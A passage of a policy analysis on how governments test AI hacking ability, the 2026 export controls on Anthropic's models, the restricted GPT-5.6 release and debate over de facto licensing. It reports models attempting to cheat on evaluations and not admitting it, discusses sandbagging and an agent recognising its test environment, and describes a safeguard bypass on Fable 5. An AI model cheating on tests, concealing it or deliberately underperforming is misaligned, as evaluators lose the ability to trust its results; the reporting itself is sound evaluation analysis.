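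Most of the detailed public reports from CAISI, the NIST center, since 2025 are about Chinese models, with American ones as the comparison. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones most in software engineering and hacking. Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, was only a modest improvement. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it could solve 32 percent of the puzzles, compared with 46 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 came out in June with hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

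To combine results from many tests, the center borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and fits both to the results using this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The center then converts ability to a points scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. Across five subjects, including hacking, CAISI (2026) scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. A single score is convenient for setting a threshold, but it hides differences between kinds of test, such as those on which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 compare differently, and its reliability depends on the tests used to calculate it. Kimi K3's hacking score on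 this scale is based on ExploitBench alone.

### Attacks on a cyber range

AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. This includes exploring the network, stealing login details, moving from one computer to another and taking programs apart to see how they work, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. The testers record how many attempts reach the end and how many steps the model completes on average.

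Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in the model's development), which finished twice as often. The table gives AISI's results for three closed models, including both checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and the Kimi K3 result it produced jointly with the NIST center. The intervals are calculated from the number of successes.

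| Model | Published (2026) | Attempts completed | Exact 95% interval | Average steps (of 32) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% | 17 |

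By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, four publicly released closed models had finished the range. The two most reliable, which the assessment doesn't name, finished it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the sections involving ordinary office computers. The newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. Although the plant was simulated, this is better evidence than the Monterrey break-in that a model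 can reach control equipment and interfere with it.

### What ten attempts can prove

Ten attempts are too few to establish that Mythos Preview became twice as good in a month. A model that succeeds 45 percent of the time will, by chance, sometimes succeed in three of ten attempts and sometimes in six.

For 3 successes in 10, the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to about 65 percent. A model with a true success rate of about 7 percent would have only a 2.5 percent chance of doing that well or better, and a model with a true rate of about 65 percent would have only a 2.5 percent chance of doing that badly or worse. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from 26 to 88 percent, so the two intervals overlap from about 26 to 65 percent.

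Scores with overlapping intervals can still differ by a statistically significant amount, but a direct comparison shows that the two checkpoints' scores, 3 and 6 successes in ten attempts each, do not. If the checkpoints were equally good and chance alone split the nine successes between them, a gap of three or more would appear about 37 percent of the time. The newer checkpoint probably is better, since it also completed "Cooling Tower", but these scores don't prove it. Testers would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 percent. A large gap is easier to confirm. If Kimi K3 and the best American model were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as that between 1 and 7 successes only about 2 percent of the time.

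Any pass-or-fail threshold has the same problem. Suppose a government wanted to cover every model that could finish a range at least half the time. After ten attempts, only 0, 1, 9 or 10 successes would give a 95 percent interval that excludes 50 percent. If the government covered every model with five or more successes, it would have a 17 percent chance of missing a model whose true success rate is 60 percent, and a 37 percent chance of wrongly covering one whose true rate is 40 percent. With 100 attempts and a cutoff of 50 successes, both chances would fall below 3 percent.

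Computing costs are not a good reason to stop at ten runs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full run on "The Last Ones" cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500. Newer models may cost more. Someone also has to check the records of each run, which could well cost more than the computing.

Running more attempts on one range reduces only the error due to chance. It doesn't show how the model would do on a different network, and small changes in set-up can also change a score. The NIST center gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in early July and 24 percent in the joint assessment later that month. The joint assessment doesn't explain the change. If the threshold had been 23 percent, the model would have been below it on the first score and above it on the second.

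It makes sense to treat a threshold as a band and retest models near it. If the testers still can't tell whether a model crosses the threshold, they should probably count it as covered. Under the June order, a false alarm means some paperwork and up to 30 days of shared access for a cooperative developer, whereas a missed model could reach its first users before anyone has warned the makers of the software it can break. It is unknown how many attempts the NSA makes or whether it allows for chance.

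### From a high score to a threat to infrastructure

A high score is sometimes treated as proof that a model endangers power or water supplies. That conclusion depends on four claims:

- The model earned its score by hacking the target, without a shortcut.
- It could do the same on a network that someone is defending.
- It could go on to disrupt the machinery at a real site.
- People who want to do this can get the model with its hacking ability intact.

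AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software for the answer. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. These figures count attempts, most of which may have failed. AISI staff read the records of the institute's published tests by hand and found no successful cheating, though they may have missed some. Asking the models is little help, because they did not reliably admit to cheating. But on a long range, staff should notice if a model skips from step 5 to step 32, so cheating probably hasn't inflated the range scores.

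The claim about defended networks has much less support. AISI's published range results come from networks with no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. On a defended network, a security team could respond to those alarms and cut off the intruder long before step 32. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders for this reason, and AISI said in May that it was adding them. The model also starts inside the test network, which contains a deliberate path to the target that a real network may not have.

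Still, many real networks have nobody monitoring them. A small-town utility with no security staff may be closer to "The Last Ones" than to a bank. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has access. That describes many of the rural hospitals and local utilities that the June order is meant to help.

Industrial plants differ from one another more than office networks do. A chemical works and a sewage station may use different controllers, and two sewage stations may use the same controller for different jobs. Completing one simulation is therefore weak evidence of how a model would perform at another site. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that few attackers reach industrial machinery, and that the ones who do real damage are those who understand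 it. The article cites researchers at the security company Kaspersky, who call many recent attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

A model could supply some of the missing knowledge, and an attacker can cause trouble without much of it. Intruders whom the security firm Profero linked to Iran locked operators out of a food plant's control system by changing the central controller's login details. In a separate case, they wiped a controller's configuration. A model that can break into the control network could presumably do either. "Cooling Tower" adds some support, but testers would need to simulate several plants with different equipment before they could say much about infrastructure in general.

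Attackers' access to a model depends mainly on how it is released. The high scores of closed American models come from versions with filters switched off, which customers can't normally use. Developers of open models can't restrict access this way. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 refused to help build attack code in the government tests, and Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once, about three months after the first closed model did. Moonshot AI planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. In July, AISI estimated that the leading open models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. When a closed model scores high, anyone may therefore be able to download a similarly capable model within a year.

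All this makes the inference fairly strong for poorly defended office networks and much weaker for the machinery behind them.

### Why a low score is less informative

A low score is a weaker basis for calling a model safe, because an attacker who uses more computing or better tools than the testers did may later get further with the same model. AISI runs its models with a simple set of tools and limits how much computing they can use. On its ranges, each tenfold increase in the computing used during an attempt improves performance by roughly the same amount, and AISI saw no sign of this leveling off at the largest amounts it tried.

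Attackers can also build on each other's work. RAND observed one model using the progress a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. A model that fails when it starts from scratch might succeed if another intruder has left a way in.

Testers can get a better estimate of a model's hacking ability by giving it more computing power and better tools, and by repeating the test as these improve, but they can't anticipate every improvement. If a model fails, they can fairly report that it failed under certain conditions with a certain budget, but they don't have enough evidence to say that it "cannot" attack a utility.

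A model might also recognize that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and took steps to hide who ran it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows that an agent can recognize a test environment, but not that it will underperform in one. AISI has tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging. High scores remain meaningful even if models sandbag, because a model can't fake completing a 32-step attack.

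### Who checks the tester

The choices that determine a score in the NSA's tests, such as the type of test, the number of attempts and the computing budget, are all secret, so outsiders can't judge those choices or catch mistakes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The director must consult other officials, but they may not have the time or expertise to repeat the measurements.

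Mistakes are likely enough to justify checking the tests a second time. AISI, which has years of experience, found that it had accidentally made one of its hacking tasks impossible to solve. If a classified test had the same fault, a dangerous model could score below the threshold, and few people would be able to notice.

Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. These centers work for the government under long-term agreements. Her examples include MITRE's national security center, the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon. The centers already have secure facilities, cleared staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models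 they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks this is manageable because the centers are already under contract.

The proposal deals better with developers' influence than with the NSA's. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which would choose the assessors and already pays them. An assessor that embarrassed the NSA might worry about its next contract. Congress or the White House could reduce this problem by having the assessors also report to someone outside the department. Even an assessor that wasn't fully independent could rerun a sample of tests, check the error margins and compare the classified results with the NIST center's public ones, though the 30-day window would leave little time.

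None of this requires the NSA to publish its questions. The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest how much public tests can overstate a model's ability. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier, while the NIST center put it eight months behind. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, and by 16 on PortBench, the center's private programming test. The wider gap on the private test is what one would expect if V4 Pro had learned from public tests, but it isn't proof, because the two tests contain different tasks and V4 Pro also trailed by 14 points on the center's hacking puzzles, which are public.

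A test can be private but unclassified, like PortBench. Classification is easier to justify when the tasks would reveal which flaws or methods of attack the NSA knows about, but it makes testing harder to arrange. The NIST center reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, which meant sending its questions to the models. To protect classified questions, the NSA would need to run a developer's model in a secure facility, and the developer would have to trust the agency with it.

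## Whether the voluntary framework is voluntary

In Executive Order 14409, President Trump described the testing framework as voluntary and said it imposed no licensing requirement. Ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department used a different law to force two of Anthropic's models offline. Two weeks after that, OpenAI held back its newest models at the government's request. Critics on the left and the right concluded that developers now need permission to release a powerful model.

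### Requests and licenses

Whether the critics are right depends on what would happen to a developer that refused. Three different arrangements can look the same from outside, because in each of them the developer waits until officials are satisfied:

- A free request is one that a company can refuse without cost. If the NIST center asks for two more weeks of testing and the developer releases its model anyway, the center may be annoyed, but nothing else happens.
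- A backed request also leaves the company legally free to refuse, but the company has good reason to expect that the government would then use some other power against it. Officials don't have to state the threat.
- A legal license is permission that a statute or a valid regulation requires. A company that goes ahead without it breaks the law and risks penalties.

A request is a backed one only if there is some evidence that officials would use their powers against a company for refusing that particular request, such as a warning or the treatment of an earlier company that said no. Having powers they could abuse isn't enough, because nearly every large company depends on the government for something. A de facto licensing regime exists when officials routinely make backed requests, so that developers have to satisfy them before each major release.

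### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of selected defenders. Before the launch, the company cooperated with voluntary testing, in which the US government, Britain's AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards.

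Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around those safeguards. With their prompts, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit it. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses these letters to tell an individual company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. They take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. The bureau had used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. This one required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own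 foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. It warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

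The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the administration and Anthropic gave different accounts of it. David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). Anthropic mentioned no such request that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

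Anthropic later tested other models to gauge how much the technique had revealed. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

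The government published no evidence for its view. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the NIST center. But Anthropic says researchers from that center tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The center might have thought the safeguards were strong overall and still worried about one gap. If Anthropic reports the center's view correctly, though, the case for an emergency order looks weak.

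On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of these partners as organizations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". For two weeks, the controls had therefore taken a defensive tool away from some of the people the June order was meant to help.

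Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. It blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick's letter listed three promises by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for bringing them back and gave no right to a hearing or an appeal.

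If Sacks's account is right, officials made a request, the company refused, and a ban followed within hours, so the request was backed by the government's power to impose a ban. If there was no clear request, the government went almost straight to a legal requirement. Assuming the letter was valid, Anthropic needed a license from 12 June, but only to give foreigners access. It could lawfully have kept serving Americans if it had been able to identify them. Its earlier cooperation with government testers had not protected it.

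### Whether using a model is an export

The department gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that applies when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second fits badly because the letter covered every foreigner, so Anthropic needed a license even to let a Canadian accountant use Fable 5. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

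A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, even on American soil, but the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The bureau also excludes object code, the form of a program that machines run, even though an engineer can, with effort, recover readable source code from it. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to a model is a similar case.

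Past practice also counts against the department. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules, and companies have relied on those opinions since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the bureau the power to regulate such use, which suggests that members thought the bureau didn't already have it.

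The government has two reasonable answers. The first is that foreign developers can query a model on a massive scale and train their own on the replies (distillation), so access may give away much of what makes the model valuable. The second is that a reply containing working attack code might itself count as controlled technology. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. But the second answer would better support controlling dangerous replies than controlling the whole model.

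Rozenshtein thinks a control on the weights would have the firmest legal basis. But it wouldn't have reached ordinary users, who never receive the weights, and would mainly have shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Anthropic complied with the controls on the first evening. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left much less for a court to stop. The government can evidently still back a request with a power of doubtful legality if that power takes effect before the courts can act.

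### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the model's launch, and chief executive Sam Altman had met White House officials in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

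The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A person familiar with the matter said officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

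On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies. The limit applied to all three versions, from Sol, the most powerful, to Luna, the fast and cheap one. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that these partners' participation "has been shared with the government". According to Axios, the government had approved them, and Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that customers had to be cleared first. If OpenAI had to wait for officials to clear the list, it was asking for permission rather than only giving notice.

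OpenAI said it did not want such a process to "become the long-term default", because the process kept good tools from cyber defenders, among others. It said it had agreed to the process because it was "the strongest path to broader availability" within weeks. It also argued that Sol was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks.

The NIST center then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and GPT-5.6 went on general release two days later. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. But *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie,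 2026) reports that OpenAI had itself said it received a green light from government leaders. Altman did not say what OpenAI changed during the talks, so outsiders can't judge whether the 13-day delay made the model any safer.

OpenAI needed no license and could legally have made GPT-5.6 available to everyone on 26 June. Some evidence suggests that it agreed to the request freely. OpenAI was already working with officials before Commerce acted against Anthropic, and nobody has reported an explicit threat. The company may also have hoped to influence the framework the government was then writing.

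The evidence that the request was backed by a threat is stronger. OpenAI dropped the launch plan it preferred while Fable 5 was still offline, and one of the officials it had to satisfy had signed the letter to Anthropic. Kessler later came close to stating the threat outright. When a member of the House committee asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the pathway in the June order. S&P Global reported this on 17 July, after GPT-5.6 was public, so it doesn't prove what OpenAI feared in June, but the next developer will know from it what to expect.

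### The argument that this is de facto licensing

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, had predicted when the president signed the June order that it would turn into involuntary licensing. On 26 June he wrote that events had proved him right, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning think tank where he works. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion in August. The argument they share has four steps:

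1. The government can impose heavy costs on a developer whose release it dislikes.
2. It has done so, to Anthropic.
3. OpenAI then changed a release because the government asked.
4. The release of a powerful model therefore depends on the government's permission.

The two think tanks worry about different consequences. Ball complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company has to do to get approval. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, similarly called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in a remark to Politico that PYMNTS reprinted. The Center for American Progress is more worried about favoritism. In its article, the center imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee, or delaying a model whose maker competes with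 a company in which the president's family has invested. The center offers no evidence that either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

The White House replies that the order itself disclaims licensing. This doesn't answer most critics, who argue that the government can use other powers to back the framework, not that the order created a license. The disclaimer left export control law unchanged, and Commerce used that law against Anthropic.

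A better reply is that officials had a specific security concern each time. A government that ignored a model with such hacking ability would also deserve criticism. Rozenshtein noted in June that the administration reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. If so, the two cases look more like responses to emergencies than parts of a system.

This reply counts somewhat against the word "regime", but less against the claim that developers needed permission. A drug regulator also has reasons for holding a medicine back, and the manufacturer still needs its approval. The concern about Fable 5 also looks weak given what other models could do. The person who spoke to Axios about GPT-5.6 described a general practice rather than a one-off emergency: "This is what's happening with models of that caliber."

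The companies' statements can be read as consent. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. Altman said in July that government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick". According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an OpenAI executive told Politico that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations.

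Both companies, however, were supporting a process that did not yet exist. Anthropic wants a transparent process that Congress has written into law, and said the June letter did not meet that standard. OpenAI publicly objected to the process it had just been through. Praise from a company that will soon need officials' goodwill again is also weak evidence. Just Security suggests that the big developers may also be content because a small circle of approved firms and partners would help them keep out competitors. If that is their motive, they may be willing participants, but smaller firms could still find the system coercive.

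The conclusion seems right for models as capable as Mythos 5 in June and July 2026. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could keep such a model on general release, or put it there without serious risk, until officials were satisfied. This doesn't show that every frontier release now works this way.

A request backed by government pressure leaves a company with less legal recourse than a license would. A licensing law would normally include criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal, but a company that gives in to a request has no official decision to challenge in court. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that major policies increasingly take the form of private letters to single companies.

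The threat could also make testing less useful. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with the NIST center if what they disclose can trigger enforcement. That would hurt infrastructure operators, because the center can warn them only about weaknesses it knows of.

### Other powers the government could use

Export control is the strongest power officials have used so far, mainly because it is quick. Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter, unlike an ordinary license application, does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He confirmed that the letter to Anthropic had gone through no interagency review.

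It has limits apart from the legal doubts. It applies only to access by foreigners, so a developer that learned to verify nationality could keep its American customers. Using it also damages the administration's policy of selling American AI abroad. Ball told Axios that the willingness to withdraw the best models from all foreign users so abruptly showed that the strategy behind the government's AI export program was "no longer relevant" to decision makers. Rozenshtein thought officials had reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole industry.

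The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to demand reports, is better suited to collecting information than to stopping a release. The president can also use it to make companies put defense orders ahead of other business. Such an order might get the NSA early access to a model, if a court agreed that it was necessary for national defense. Neither power plainly lets the president stop a developer from selling the same model to the public.

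Emergency sanctions law lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. It covers some cloud services, and the Treasury has used it to cut off certain services to Russia. The Harvard Law Review essay finds it an even weaker basis for controlling access to a model. Congress has barred the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", which may well include a chatbot's answers. In addition, the existing emergency order on information technology is aimed at imports from foreign adversaries, whereas Anthropic was selling an American product abroad.

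The government can also set conditions as a customer. In June, the General Services Administration was considering a rule that would set privacy and security standards for companies whose language models process government information. Such rules can be strict without raising much legal doubt, since a buyer may choose what it buys. But they bind only companies that want the government's business, and a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere can decline it.

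In March 2026 the Pentagon went beyond ordinary purchasing and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. The Center for American Progress links the designation to Anthropic's attempt to negotiate the terms of a contract for AI on classified systems, so the dispute did not begin with a model release. Rozenshtein calls the designation "legally dubious", and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in July.

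Such a designation can cost a company defense contracts and damage its reputation, but it can't take a model off the market. It probably gave officials little additional leverage over Anthropic in June, since the company had already lost the Pentagon's goodwill. It is a more effective warning to OpenAI, which had a contract to lose. The designation also makes it harder to believe that the export controls were purely about security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But the Commerce Department had a testing agreement with the company at the same time, so the government was hardly acting on a single plan.

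### Why a testing requirement would probably need Congress

In May, when the White House was still considering mandatory vetting, *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026) discussed why the executive branch had no clear authority to impose it. An executive order can't create that authority. The statutes behind the powers above deal with exports, military supply, sanctions and government purchasing, and none was written for vetting models. A developer that sells only to Americans and has no federal contracts could argue that no law requires it to show a model to the NSA before release.

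The House's behavior strengthens the doubt. If the House thought the bureau needed a new law to control remote access by foreigners, a court would probably be reluctant to read the existing law as granting a much broader power over domestic releases.

Commerce could make its use of export law more predictable without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it set technical thresholds and publish them in a holding category of the export control list. Every developer would then know which model abilities worry the government. The thresholds would still cover only exports and depend on treating a model, or access to it, as something export law can control.

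Officials can also bargain for what they can't order. On the day Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. It also promised access to the safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and a share of its computing power for government research. No statute required any of this. Such a bargain binds only one company, so it is a poor substitute for a general rule, but it can still produce a good deal of testing.

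### Later releases

Two cases only two weeks apart can't show whether approval became routine. Later releases, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4, are a better test because the government had finished its framework by then and could no longer call its approach a stopgap.

A limited first release is not, by itself, strong evidence about whether the framework is voluntary. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April on its own initiative, before there was any order. It matters more whether officials approved the first customers, and whether the developer waited to hear from those officials before releasing the model to everyone. A minor update may not be relevant, since Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier.

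Altman said in July that "our next model" would go much more smoothly because OpenAI now understood how to deal with the government. He evidently expected to go through the process again and seemed to regard it as routine, though he could have meant routine testing without routine approval.

The most direct evidence would be the emails about cleared partners that the government is withholding from Protect Democracy, but their dates are known. They begin the day before OpenAI's limited preview, so the first ones are probably about GPT-5.6, and they continue until 17 September, ten weeks after that model's general release. Some of the later emails may be about Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to it. Others could well be about newer models. Either way, officials kept clearing partners after the summer's disputes ended.

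This indicates that government approval of early partners became a continuing practice, but not that developers needed approval for the public release that followed, so it supports a narrower claim than the one critics make. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, was still calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in October.

Even the full correspondence might not show whether developers were free to refuse the requests, because a developer that always agrees never learns what would happen if it refused. If Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic did refuse once, and it lost 18 days of sales of its newest public model.

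## Early access for the defenders of infrastructure

Executive Order 14409 is meant to give defenders a head start. The NSA would identify a model that is unusually good at hacking, and selected organizations would get it before anyone else so they could repair the flaws it finds before attackers have an equally good tool. Section 3 of the order covers the testing and early access, and Section 2 covers the defenders' side. By December 2026, the government had made much more public about the defenders' side than about the testing and early access.

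### The tasks in Section 2

Section 2 of the order gave CISA 30 days, until 2 July, to issue directives and guidance. These had to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems and expand services that use AI for defense. They also had to help state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The Treasury had the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. Further clauses covered military and intelligence systems, grants for finding flaws with AI, and hiring security specialists through a federal program called Tech Force.

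| Task | Due | Reported by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directives for federal agencies | 2 July | New repair deadlines, issued 10 June |
| Clearinghouse | 2 July | GOLD EAGLE, announced 14 July |
| Defense of military and intelligence systems | 2 July | New security rules, which the White House cited on 25 November |
| Access to tools for small operators | 2 July | A White House claim of wider private-sector access to advanced models |
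| Hiring through Tech Force | 1 August | Nearly 500 engineers in less than a year |

The hiring figure and the military rules come from a White House statement summarized in IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The count covers most of a year, so some of the engineers probably joined before the order.

### Repair deadlines for federal agencies

CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 eight days after the president signed the order. It requires civilian agencies to rank flaws by four criteria: whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether CISA's catalog lists the flaw as already exploited, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets at least three of the criteria, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching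 efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Earlier deadlines averaged two to three weeks. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that if a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency must also check whether intruders have already used it.

Meeting three criteria is enough for a flaw to get the three-day deadline. This matters for early access because a flaw that a defender has just discovered won't be in the catalog, but it can still qualify on the other criteria.

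CISA studied one agency and found that about 1 percent of its flaws would need repair within three days, while some 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade. If that agency is typical, agencies can find time for the urgent repairs by postponing the rest. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog, still doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet the three-day deadline. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic" and points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch yet. Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines, so there was no record yet of whether they could.

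The directive focuses on the edge of the network. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) reports that CISA chose this focus because intruders already inside a network mostly use valid passwords and weak settings instead of software flaws. The Monterrey attack fits this explanation. Claude tried to log in to the server that led to the control systems, and faster patching would not have stopped that attempt.

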